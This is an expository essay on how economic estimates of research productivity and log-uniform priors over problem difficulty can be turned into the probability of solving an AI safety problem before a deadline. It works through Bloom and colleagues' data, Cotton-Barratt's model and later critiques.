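# From research growth rates to the chance of solving a safety problem in time

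## What growth studies measure and what safety models need

Research productivity is the progress a field gets from a given amount of research effort. Economists estimate it for mature fields, which have decades of records on both research spending and results, such as the number of transistors on a computer chip or the bushels of corn from an acre. Forecasters in AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, also want to know how much more research would help. But growth studies estimate a rate of improvement for a given effort, while safety forecasters need the probability that researchers will solve a problem before a deadline, usually the arrival of AI powerful enough to cause the harm. That probability also depends on how much progress the solution still requires and how much time remains.

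### The accounting behind research productivity

The most discussed growth study of this kind is by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb: Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured research effort and its results across several industries and in the United States economy as a whole. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) had circulated an earlier version under the same title, which sets out the method at length. They begin with an identity:

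growth rate of output = research productivity × research effort

The identity is always true because the economists define research productivity as the growth rate divided by the research effort. It becomes an empirical claim when combined with the assumption that research productivity stays constant. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology growing exponentially forever, and a permanent increase in their number permanently raises the growth rate. Many models of economic growth make this assumption, often for convenience, and the study tests it.

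To compare research effort across decades, the economists divide research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Clancy's review for the OECD, gives the example of an industry that spends $20 million in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Its effort is 1,000 researchers in both years. The spending includes equipment as well as salaries, so this number is not a headcount.

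The cleanest result is for computer chips. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years, a steady rate of around 35 percent a year. To maintain that rate, the industry needed more than 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year. Across the industry-wide measures that Bloom and colleagues tried, the fall ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on whose research is counted. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

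For crops, the economists measured output as the growth rate of yields per acre. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 percent a year, while research on them expanded much faster. The result again depends on which research counts. If only work on better seed counts, research productivity fell for all four crops. If work on pesticides and other crop protection also counts, it fell less for corn, soybeans and wheat, and rose for cotton.

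Medicine required different measures. For new drugs, the output is the number of new compounds the US Food and Drug Administration approves each year. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) found in the *Online Appendix* to the published article that effort rose 9-fold, while research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered, leaving it 5-fold lower in 2014. For cancer and heart disease, the output is years of life saved. Spending by disease is hard to find, so the economists used counts of scientific publications, or of clinical trials alone, as a stand-in for effort.

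| Field and period | Output | Rise in effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 1971–2014 | Growth rate of transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, seed research only, 1969–2009 | Growth rate of yield | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Corn, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | Growth rate of yield | 5.3-fold | 12-fold |
| Cotton, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | Growth rate of yield | 1.7-fold | None: a rise of about two-thirds |
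| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Approvals per year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| All cancers, by publications, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| All cancers, by trials, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, by trials, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Heart disease, by trials, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |

The cancer rows don't show that research productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it began to fall. Each published trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. A forecaster who fitted a trend to the first decade would have wrongly predicted that productivity would keep rising.

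Research productivity has fallen across the US economy as a whole, so moving on to new technologies has not made up for the decline within each one. Bloom and colleagues measured this with total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose 23-fold and research productivity fell 41-fold, about 5 percent a year. At that rate, a country has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep growing at the same speed.

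### The scale of the output is a choice

All of these results depend on what counts as a constant amount of progress. The economists define an idea as a proportional improvement, so a steady flow of ideas produces exponential growth. They acknowledge that this is a convention and say a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

Corn yields show how much the choice of scale matters. In an example that Clancy uses, American agricultural research stayed roughly level between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year, from around 100 bushels to around 150. That annual gain was 1.5 percent at the start and 1.0 percent at the end. Research productivity therefore fell by a third if yield growth is measured in percent, but did not change if it is measured in bushels. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short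 comment on the working paper, also questions why the proportional scale should be the benchmark.

Bloom and colleagues measure technological progress as proportional growth because, they argue, this is what sustains proportional growth in incomes. That is a good reason for someone who studies incomes, but a weaker one in other fields. For health, they measure progress in years of life gained instead, because life expectancy does not grow exponentially. In the United States it has risen in nearly a straight line since 1950, by 1.8 years per decade at birth and 0.9 years per decade at age 65. It rose faster in the first half of the twentieth century, by about 3.8 years per decade, which might count against a linear trend. Bloom and colleagues still treat the trend as linear because they see no slowdown after 1950, and because the life expectancy of women in whichever country leads the world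 has risen by a steady 2.4 years per decade since 1840.

Their formula for a single disease combines the two scales. The years of life a medical advance saves equal the share of deaths the disease causes, times the years a typical victim loses, times the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. Suppose a disease causes a fifth of all deaths and each victim loses ten years of life. A 5 percent fall in its death rate then saves a tenth of a year per person, or 100 years per 1,000 people. A given percentage fall in the death rate therefore adds a fixed number of years to life expectancy, so a researcher could report the same achievement on either scale.

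A growth study has to choose which output to measure before it chooses a scale. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell lists several candidates for the drug industry, including profits, approvals, patients treated and healthy years gained. He notes that healthy years gained is the most appealing measure, but nobody can measure it precisely. He found that approvals per inflation-adjusted dollar of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, far more than the 11-fold fall above. The two figures cover different periods and use different deflators. Wages have risen faster than prices, so research effort appears to grow faster when spending is adjusted for prices than when it is adjusted for wages.

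### Two derivations

The shape of the curve that links output to cumulative effort (all research effort to date) depends on the choice of scale. People often say the returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of cumulative effort adds the same amount of output. This is true of life expectancy in years but badly wrong for transistor density.

Take life expectancy first. Let it rise by k years every year, and let research effort grow exponentially at rate g. When effort has grown exponentially for a long time, its running total grows at the same rate, so after t years cumulative effort E has risen from its starting value E₀ to E₀·e^(gt). Solving for time gives t = ln(E/E₀)/g. Life expectancy after t years is its starting value L₀ plus kt, and therefore

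L = L₀ + (k/g)·ln(E/E₀)

Each doubling of cumulative effort adds (k/g)·ln 2 years of life. The American figure for k is 0.18, and a 9-fold rise in drug research over 44 years implies that g is roughly 5 percent. At those values, cumulative effort doubles about every 14 years, and each doubling comes with about 2.5 years of extra life. The total number of approved drugs follows the same pattern. Scannell puts approvals at 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, so the running total rose in a nearly straight line while effort grew exponentially.

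This derivation assumes very little about research, which is a weakness. It takes one quantity that rose linearly over time and another that rose exponentially, and eliminates time from the two equations. Any other quantity that rose linearly over those decades would also come out as logarithmic in medical research effort, even if medical research had no effect on it. The formula therefore describes what happened, but does not show that suddenly doubling effort would have brought the 2.5 years forward.

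For chips, crops and the wider economy, Bloom and colleagues propose an equation in which research itself gets harder as the technology improves. Write A for the output index, S for current research effort, and b for the strength of the diminishing returns:

dA/dt = a·S·A^(1−b), with b above zero

Dividing both sides by A shows that research productivity equals a·A^(−b), which shrinks as A grows. To find the curve, move the A terms to one side and integrate. The result is A^b = A₀^b + a·b·E, where E now counts effort from the moment when A stood at A₀. Once the field has come a long way from its starting level, the first term hardly matters, and

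A ≈ (a·b·E)^(1/b)

Output is then a power of cumulative effort. Taking logarithms gives ln A = (1/b)·ln E plus a constant, so the logarithm of output, not output itself, is logarithmic in cumulative effort. Each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies A by 2^(1/b). Unlike the first derivation, this one holds for any path of effort, steady or not, if the equation is right.

When effort grows exponentially, the equation also implies that output grows at the growth rate of effort divided by b, which gives a way to estimate b. Chip density grew 35 percent a year while research productivity fell 7 percent a year, so b is 7/35, or 0.2. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) gives the same figure for chips and about 3 for the American economy. At these values, doubling cumulative effort multiplies transistor density by 2⁵, or 32, and the economy's productivity by only 1.26. For corn,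 the working paper's estimates of 4.5 and 7.2 imply gains of about 17 and 10 percent per doubling. The estimates depend somewhat on the choice of wage series. In the appendix by Bloom and colleagues, two alternative series leave b at 0.2 for chips and lower the economy's b to about 2.5.

The value of b also determines whether gains in a particular field get harder in absolute terms (bushels), only in percentage terms, or not at all. At b = 0, research productivity is constant and output grows exponentially with cumulative effort. At b = 1, each unit of effort adds the same absolute amount, as in Clancy's corn example. Above 1, even absolute gains get harder, as Jones notes of the American economy. Chips are well below 1. Their density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while effort rose 18-fold, so a researcher at the end of the period added over a hundred thousand times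 as many transistors per chip as one at the start. Chips have the mildest diminishing returns in the study, despite their famous decline in research productivity, which was so fast because effort rose rapidly and density rose with it.

The value of b for corn is 1 in one account and about 7 in another. The lower figure, from Clancy's example, uses agricultural research as a whole, which barely grew over his period. The higher one uses research on corn seed alone, which grew 23-fold over a longer period. Anyone applying an estimate to a young field, where it is even less clear which research is relevant, should expect at least this much uncertainty.

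The equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress at any given moment. If researchers duplicate each other's work, S should have an exponent below one. Bloom and colleagues set the exponent to one for simplicity and report that economists have no agreed value for it. With any other value, output depends on more than cumulative effort. If the exponent is below one, for example, 100 researchers working for ten years would get further than 1,000 working for one. This difference could matter a good deal for a problem with a deadline.

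### From a curve to a chance of success

So far we have discussed how research output rises. Whether a problem gets solved in time also depends on the level output has to reach. We need four terms to discuss this, which we define using a made-up example.

Suppose researchers want a tool that detects sabotage hidden in computer code, and they score their tools on an index. They have put in 1,000 researcher-years so far, and each doubling of that total has added 10 points to the best score. The problem counts as solved when a tool reaches a threshold score. If the threshold is 20 points above today's best, the field needs two more doublings, so the problem's difficulty, the total effort needed to solve it, is 4,000 researcher-years. If researchers put in 500 researcher-years annually, they will reach that total in six years, just in time for a deadline six years away. If the threshold were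 25 points away instead, the difficulty would be about 5,700 researcher-years, and they would solve the problem more than three years after the deadline.

In practice nobody knows the threshold. A forecaster might think there is a 10 percent chance that it is within 10 points, a 25 percent chance that it is within 20, and a 60 percent chance that it is within 40. In terms of effort, that means a 10 percent chance of success by 2,000 researcher-years, 25 percent by 4,000 and 60 percent by 16,000. The success curve gives the chance of success at each level of effort, and a safety model needs its value at the deadline, which is 25 percent in this case. (A common choice for the curve's shape, the log-uniform distribution, gives every doubling within some range the same probability.) A second forecaster could accept the same 10 points per doubling but think the threshold is much nearer and arrive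 at 70 percent, and the slope alone isn't enough to determine which of them is right.

The slope still matters a lot once a threshold is in place. On the power-law scale, multiplying output by some factor requires multiplying cumulative effort by that factor raised to the power b. A thousandfold improvement would take about four times the effort to date in a field that behaves like chips, and a billion times in one that behaves like the American economy.

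To get from a growth rate to a chance of success, then, a forecaster has to supply four things:

1. An index that tracks the problem. Transistor density is a fair measure of what chip researchers were trying to raise. A safety problem may have no such number, or may have one that can improve while the danger stays where it was.
2. A threshold on that index. Growth studies have no use for one, since there is no density at which chips are finished and no yield at which corn is solved.
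3. A path of future effort. In a growth study this is a matter of record, and in a forecast it is a guess with large effects. If effort has been growing 5 percent a year and then stops growing, the next doubling of cumulative effort takes 20 years where it would have taken 14, and the one after that takes 40.
4. A deadline, either a date or an event whose own timing is uncertain.

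## The case that each doubling of effort adds an equal chance of success

One way to meet these requirements is to drop the index. A forecaster who cannot measure how close a problem is to a solution still has some belief about its difficulty, and can derive a success curve from that belief. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed this in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. He argued that if nobody can guess a problem's difficulty even to within a factor of ten, every doubling of cumulative effort should add about the same chance of success.

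The essays contain two separate arguments for logarithmic returns. The first starts from a forecaster's uncertainty about a single problem and derives the probability of solving it. The second is about the benefits that come from a field with many problems. A safety model needs the probability, which only the first argument gives, but most of the evidence in the essays is for the second.

### One problem of unknown difficulty

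Cotton-Barratt starts from the simplifying assumption that researchers solve the problem completely once they have put in D units of effort, and achieve nothing before that. In hindsight, a graph of success against effort would be a single step at D, but nobody knows D in advance, so the estimated chance of success rises smoothly with effort. Luck and the quality of the researchers also matter, but he expects them to change the curve very little.

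The argument is meant for one-off problems that don't resemble a large class of past tasks. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values. Giving a laptop to every child is also hard, but anyone could estimate the cost fairly well, so it doesn't qualify. As a rough test, he suggests that a forecaster is ignorant enough for the argument to apply if they give no tenfold range of difficulty more than 30 percent of the probability.

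On a logarithmic scale, a belief like this is wide and probably has one smooth hump. He replaces the hump with a flat box, which is the log-uniform distribution. Let x be the lowest effort at which a solution is plausible and y the highest. The chance of success by effort z is the share of the box to the left of z:

P(success by effort z) = log(z/x) / log(y/x), for z between x and y

Suppose x is 100 researcher-years and y is a million. The box then covers four factors of ten, so the chance of success is 25 percent by 1,000 researcher-years, 50 percent by 10,000 and 75 percent by 100,000. Each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points. A box wide enough to pass the 30 percent test gives each doubling at most 9 points before work begins.

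One more unit of effort adds a 1/(z·ln(y/x)) chance of success, which is inversely proportional to z, the effort already spent. A researcher-year therefore adds ten times as much chance of success in a field that has had 1,000 researcher-years as in one that has had 10,000.

The logarithm here comes entirely from the forecaster's belief, unlike the one in the life expectancy formula, and the calculation uses no records of research output.

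He admits that the box is never exactly right, since no probability distribution can be flat everywhere, but he thinks it is rarely wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. It does worse when the forecaster knows something about the problem's structure. If part of the work is routine and will certainly take 1,000 units, success is impossible below 1,000 and may be especially likely just above it. If a slow but reliable method would take 100,000 units, the probability is concentrated there instead.

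In a later comment he called the model "essentially an ignorance prior", a starting belief for someone who knows nothing about the problem's structure. He gave the COVID-19 vaccine as an example of a problem where people knew more than that. Nobody had spent anything on a vaccine when the virus emerged, but it was obvious that going from $1 million to $2 million would achieve almost nothing, because the money had to cover distribution to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would give a real chance of success.

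He also warns against judging progress by the number of sub-questions answered, because one of them may account for nearly all the difficulty. A field that has answered nine of ten sub-questions could still have most of its work ahead.

### Updating after failure

Those probabilities apply before anyone starts work. If effort reaches z without a solution, the forecaster learns that the difficulty is greater than z, cuts off the part of the box below z, and rescales the rest. The chance that one more unit of effort solves the problem becomes 1/(z·ln(y/z)).

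For example, suppose a problem will take between one and about a million researcher-years to solve, a range of 20 equally likely doublings. At the start, each doubling has a 5 percent chance of containing the solution. If researchers work through the first ten doublings, or about 1,000 researcher-years, without solving the problem, ten remain, so the next one has a 10 percent chance. If they don't solve it then either, the one after has a chance of one in nine.

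The chance keeps rising because the forecaster was certain that a million researcher-years would be enough, so each failed doubling leaves fewer in which success could come. Cotton-Barratt also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. Under it, after z units of effort have failed, the next unit has a chance of α/z, where the constant α determines how much probability lies on very high difficulties. The chance of success in the next doubling is then 1 − 2^(−α), however many doublings have failed. An α of 0.15 gives about 10 percent. He thinks people will find it easier to guess an upper limit than a value for α.

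Both distributions assume that a solution exists. Suppose the forecaster starts with a 30 percent chance that the problem has no solution and spreads the other 70 percent evenly over the 20 doublings, 3.5 percent on each. Ten failed doublings eliminate 35 percent of the original probability. That leaves 35 percent on the later doublings and 30 percent on there being no solution, or 65 percent in all. The next doubling's chance of success is therefore 3.5/65, or about 5 percent.

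Failure is evidence that no solution exists, and by this point it has lowered the chance that one does from 70 to 54 percent. Multiplying the earlier 10 percent by 70 percent, which gives 7 percent, would therefore overstate the chance of success.

| Doublings spent without success | Chance from the next doubling if a solution certainly exists | Chance from the next doubling with a 30% prior chance of insolubility | Updated chance of insolubility |
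|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 3.5% | 30% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 36% |
| 10 | 10% | 5.4% | 46% |
| 15 | 20% | 7.4% | 63% |
| 19 | 100% | 10% | 90% |

The forecast depends on how many more times effort doubles before the deadline. Suppose ten doublings have passed without success and the deadline is ten years away. If cumulative effort doubles every two years, there will be five more doublings, and the chance of success is 50 percent, or 27 percent with the correction for insolubility. If it doubles every ten years, there will be only one more, and the chance is 10 percent, or 5 percent with the correction.

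Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied the single-problem argument to AI safety. If the chance of success rises with the logarithm of all the work done before AI arrives, an extra year of work is worth more in scenarios where AI arrives early, because less work is done in them overall. He collected guesses from colleagues at his institute. By their median guesses, AI within 20 years was about a fifth as likely as AI in the 50 years after that, but a late arrival would allow ten times as much work. After a small adjustment for how relevant today's work would be, extra effort aimed at the early scenario was about three times as valuable as effort aimed at the late one. A second model, in which today's work attracts more work later, favoured the late scenario by a factor of about 1.5. The guesses varied widely (from 1.4 to 30 for the ratio of total work),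 so the threefold figure is best read as an illustration.

### A bad approach or a hard problem

The box model counts a unit of effort the same wherever researchers spend it, but some of the approaches they work on are dead ends. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026), the economist Nicholas Wu models a solver who can spend resources to think up new approaches, each with a fixed chance of being valid. Work on a valid approach produces a breakthrough at a random time, sooner on average if the problem is easy than if it is hard, while work on a flawed approach never produces one. Until a breakthrough happens, the solver can't tell whether the approach is flawed or the problem is hard.

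A solver who knew the problem's difficulty would do best to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and then drop it for good. But when the difficulty is uncertain, the failure of a second approach makes the problem look harder. The first approach's failure is then weaker evidence that it was flawed, so the solver goes back to it. In one of Wu's numerical examples, each approach has a 75 percent chance of being valid, easy problems are solved twice as fast as hard ones, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard at the start. The solver works on the first approach until time 1.06 and on the second until 2.12, then splits effort between them until 2.25 before thinking up a third.

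Long failure has a stranger effect. Suppose N approaches have each received K units of effort without success. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is hard is

P(hard) = h·S_H^N / (h·S_H^N + (1 − h)·S_E^N), where S = 1 − v + v·e^(−λK)

In this formula, h is the initial chance that the problem is hard, v is the chance that an approach is valid, and λ is the rate of breakthroughs, which is lower for hard problems (in S_H) than for easy ones (in S_E). With the numbers from Wu's example and a single approach, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 60 percent after one unit of failed effort. After five units it falls back to almost 50 percent, because the solver is then 99 percent sure that the approach was flawed, and failure with a flawed approach is no evidence of how hard the problem is. If the solver had instead spent one unit on each of five approaches and failed, the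 chance that the problem is hard would be 88 percent.

The box model treats those two histories as identical, because the total effort is the same. A forecaster who uses it for a real field should check how many different approaches the effort went into. A thousand researcher-years spent on one exhausted approach may have ruled out much less than the formula implies.

Wu's model also shows that the logarithm doesn't come from the search process. Suppose the difficulty is known, and each new approach has a 10 percent chance of working within its allotted effort. The chance of success is 10 percent after one approach, 19 after two, 34 after four, 57 after eight, 81 after sixteen and 97 after thirty-two. Each doubling adds between 9 and 25 points. The gains become roughly equal only when the forecaster's uncertainty about the 10 percent figure spans several orders of magnitude. Wu gives difficulty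 just two possible values, so his model doesn't produce equal gains.

### A field of many problems

Cotton-Barratt's other argument is about areas that contain many separate problems, such as a research field or a campaign for a range of policy changes. He assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are on average as valuable as easier ones, and that no single problem is far more valuable than the rest.

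Imagine ten problems that take about 1 unit of effort each, ten that take about 10 and ten that take about 100. The three batches take roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 units in total, and each delivers about the same total benefit, so the field has to multiply its effort by ten to get the same benefit again. An observer could check these returns afterwards, whereas the single-problem argument describes only what to expect in advance.

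The result might depend on the order in which researchers take up the problems, so he considers three ways of choosing:

- **Optimal selection:** researchers know every benefit and difficulty, and start with the problems that offer the most benefit per unit of effort.
- **Difficulty-based selection:** they know only the difficulties, and start with the easiest.
- **Naive selection:** they know nothing, and divide their effort equally among all the open problems at once.

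Real researchers know more than nothing and less than everything. If both extremes produce roughly logarithmic returns, then real fields probably do too.

He tests this with 100 problems of equal benefit. The easiest takes 1 unit of effort and each of the others takes 5 percent more than the one before, so the hardest takes 125 and the whole set takes 2,610. (His own total of 2,484 omits the hardest problem.) With equal benefits, optimal selection is the same as starting with the easiest. Working through the example gives these totals:

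| Effort spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

When researchers start with the easiest problems, each doubling of effort solves 13 or 14 more, which is very close to logarithmic. When they work on the problems in parallel, successive doublings add 17, 18 and 22. Returns then diminish more slowly than a logarithm because each solved problem frees up effort for the ones that remain. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the benefit of an extra unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. With 200 problems instead of 100, the factor is 1.9, so returns are nearly logarithmic.

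He suspects that the distortion is mostly an artefact, since most fields gain open questions as people work on them. A possible exception is the classification of finite simple groups, a mathematical project that had a definite end. He also expects the approximation to be poor near the beginning and end of a field.

The condition about benefits is stricter. If one discovery is worth far more than the others, total benefit jumps when researchers make it, so the curve for the field can't be smooth. He recommends the single-problem model for such cases, or perhaps a hybrid of the two models. AI safety may be such a case. If avoiding a catastrophe depends mainly on solving one problem, researchers could solve lesser problems at a steady logarithmic pace for years without solving that one.

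### What the evidence supports

*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) supports the argument about fields with data on drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. The series overview, *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, presents the law as a reasonable first approximation and treats the agreement between theory and data as a reason to be more confident in it.

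The running total of drug approvals fits the pattern, but the law is about benefits, and drugs differ in how many people they help. Scannell notes that approvals per dollar recovered a little after 2010, while the number of eligible patients per new drug fell, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Approvals can therefore rise faster than the benefit to patients.

Experience curves relate a product's price to the total amount produced or installed. According to Our World in Data, the price of solar panels fell by 20 percent with each doubling of installed capacity for more than four decades. At that rate, the price of a $100 panel falls to $80, then $64, then $51. Each doubling saves less money than the one before, so the returns are logarithmic only if we measure them as percentage reductions. Installed capacity is also a poor measure of research effort, since manufacturers learn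 from production itself.

Quality of life raises the same difficulty as life expectancy: its curve could look logarithmic even if research had not caused the rise.

These data track totals and averages built from many advances, with no threshold for solving any single problem. Even if they established the law for fields, they would not directly support the argument about a single problem.

A field's progress is indirectly linked to the chance of solving a single problem. In the example with 100 problems, 800 units of effort solve the 76 easiest, so a problem drawn at random has a 76 percent chance of being among them. If a safety problem were a random draw from a field like that, the share of the field's problems solved at each level of effort would also be the chance of having solved that one. But the single-problem argument is designed for problems that fit no such class. Forecasters also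 don't choose problems at random, since they ask about important ones that are still open after the easier ones have been solved. Records of how long individual problems took to solve would be a better test.

Cotton-Barratt also separated the two cases in a later comment. He wrote that some problems yield to many small contributions and so have logarithmic returns in hindsight, but called these a "significantly smaller class".

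### How much tractability can vary

The single-problem argument has mostly influenced decisions about where to spend money. Cotton-Barratt used it to estimate the value of research into nuclear fusion. If the world is spending R dollars a year when the solution arrives, one extra dollar spent now brings the solution forward by 1/R of a year, provided other funders don't change their plans. If a solution is worth B dollars a year, the extra dollar gains B/R dollars.

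The next step is to weight this gain by the chance that the solution arrives in each year. When spending grows exponentially, a log-uniform belief gives every year the same chance. Adding up the years makes the growth rate of spending cancel out, leaving approximately

benefit per dollar = p·B / (R·ln(y/z))

where R is now current annual spending, z is total spending to date, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. He puts spending at $5 billion a year, the benefit at $1,000 billion a year, and the chance of success at 50 percent by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each dollar brings about $22 of benefit. He offers the figure as a rough first estimate that might justify a more careful one.

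The logarithm makes the estimate fairly insensitive to how hard fusion is. If reaching a 50 percent chance took 10,000 times the spending to date instead of 100 times, the benefit would only halve, to $11 per dollar. Solubility matters much more, since lowering p from 50 to 5 percent cuts the benefit to about $2. The formula needs a further correction for problems that nobody could solve soon, such as sending people to other stars.

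All of the $22 comes from getting fusion sooner, assuming a late solution is still worth having. A safety forecaster can't use the figure in this form, because a safety solution that misses the deadline is worth nothing.

The AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa made the point about tractability more generally. People often compare causes by multiplying a problem's scale, tractability and neglectedness. Tractability here means how much of the problem a doubling of resources would solve, or how much it would add to the chance of a solution. Kwa takes 10 percent as a baseline. A problem with a tenth of that tractability would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach a 10 percent chance. He thinks most soluble problems would have a better chance than that with so large an increase, and gives a Mars colony as an example. A problem with ten times the baseline tractability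 would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. The tractability of most problems people consider should therefore lie within a hundredfold range.

He allows for exceptions. Some problems are impossible, and nobody has a plan for solving others, such as teleportation. Returns aren't logarithmic for some tasks, such as clearing a pile of rubbish, where each load takes about the same effort.

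One reader objected that Kwa had assumed his conclusion by assuming logarithmic returns. Kwa replied that he had assumed only that tractability doesn't depend much on how much work has already gone into a problem, and that the narrow range follows from this. The reply is logically sound, but when another reader asked why the assumption should hold, Kwa relied on Cotton-Barratt's model, so the two arguments are not independent.

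A second objection used the example of a school student, who might need anywhere from 10 hours for a long multiplication to 100,000 hours for a maths question far ahead of its time. The objector estimated that researchers had already spent about 100,000 hours on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, without producing an agreed solution. Kwa answered that the chance of success, judged in advance, varies less than the difficulty does. A student who has spent 100 hours on a problem without solving it should usually put the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours above 1 percent.

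The objector thought a lower figure was reasonable for a student who had tried every available tool. Kwa agreed that he could go below 1 percent for some kinds of problem, and said that much depends on whether the student can learn new methods. In Wu's terms, this is the difference between a solver who can still think of new approaches and one who has run out. Wu's solver never stops looking for new approaches if hard problems only take a long time, but stops after a finite number if they are impossible.

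Another reader argued that neglect can suggest a problem is intractable. People may not be working on it because nobody knows where to begin, or because no organisation could use the money. This reader had looked for groups that donors could fund to work on adaptation to extreme heat and found none. A doubling also means little when the starting level of effort is close to zero.

Another objection was that tractability depends on how the problem is defined. Suppose researchers will solve alignment after 20 years of work. "Solve alignment" and "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow" describe the same work today, but their tractabilities are very different. Kwa replied that anyone who knows the work takes 20 years no longer holds a log-uniform belief. That defends the model, but it also shows how quickly the model stops applying once a forecaster learns something specific.

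Even if Kwa is right, his range is narrow only for comparing causes. The scale of a problem can vary by a factor of a hundred million on the rating system he discusses, so a tenfold error in tractability rarely changes which cause ranks higher. For a forecaster, the same range runs from a 1 percent chance of success per doubling to near certainty, which allows almost any disagreement about whether researchers will solve a safety problem in time.

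The researcher Fin Moorhouse used the log-uniform formula to ask what extra effort is worth when partial progress has no value and other people are already at work. Let z₀ be the effort others will put in before the deadline, and z₁ the total with some extra effort added. The extra effort raises the chance of success by

log(z₁/z₀) / log(y/x)

Doubling the total effort adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success if the belief about the problem's difficulty is spread evenly over 4 doublings, but only 5 if it is spread over 20. Any given push is therefore less likely to decide the outcome when the uncertainty is wider. Moorhouse argues against the claim that the world is not on track to solve a problem but that one big push would solve it. This claim treats a best guess about the difficulty as certain, and so credits the push with the full value of a solution. He recommends "moderate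 fatalism", which means accepting that one's own contribution probably won't decide the outcome, while recognising that even a small added chance can justify the work.

Wider uncertainty lowers the estimated value of extra effort only if that effort would otherwise seem enough to solve the problem. Suppose the best guess is that a problem needs 50 times the effort the field will have put in by the deadline. A forecaster certain of that guess would see no value in doubling the effort, but one whose belief was spread evenly over 20 doublings, including this one, would expect it to add 5 percentage points to the chance of success.

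## The case for extending a measured trend to a threshold

Cotton-Barratt's success curve is for forecasters who know almost nothing about a problem, so it doesn't use measured progress. But suppose researchers score their work on an index that has risen for years, and they agree on the score that would count as a solution. A forecaster can then extend the trend to the deadline, allow for fluctuations, and calculate the chance that it reaches the threshold. This method has a good record in forecasting the cost of technologies, though safety problems may not have such an index.

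### Forecasting a trend and its errors

The method starts with a model of how the trend varies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock:

log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + shock

In a random walk model of technology costs, shocks accumulate, so a bad year leaves the technology permanently behind its old trend line. Forecasters often fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost instead, which assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. The random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

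Farmer and Lafond gathered cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. At each point in the past, they estimated the drift and the size of the shocks using only the six years of data up to that point, which contain five annual changes, and then forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for no more than 20 years ahead.

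The errors have two causes. Shocks accumulate, which adds to the squared error in proportion to the number of years ahead. The forecaster also gets the drift slightly wrong, and this mistake grows with the square of the number of years. For a forecast τ years ahead based on n annual changes, the average squared error should be proportional to

τ + τ²/n

With n = 5, this comes to 1.2 at one year, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. The typical error is the square root of this figure, so it is about five times as large at ten years as at one, and nine times as large at twenty. With a longer record of 30 annual changes, the twenty-year figure falls from 100 to 33.

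The actual errors grew in this way, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the plain random walk predicts. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, so that good years tend to follow good years. They added a carry-over parameter and set it to 0.63 to match the errors, and the distribution of errors then passed their statistical tests. However, estimates of the parameter from individual technologies average only about 0.25, and Farmer and Lafond could not tell whether the model was correctly specified. They also found some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

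The choice of technologies also makes the method look better than it is. The 13 that they dropped include crude oil, American corn and nuclear power, which became more expensive. They used each technology's full record to decide whether it had improved, which a forecaster at the time could not have done.

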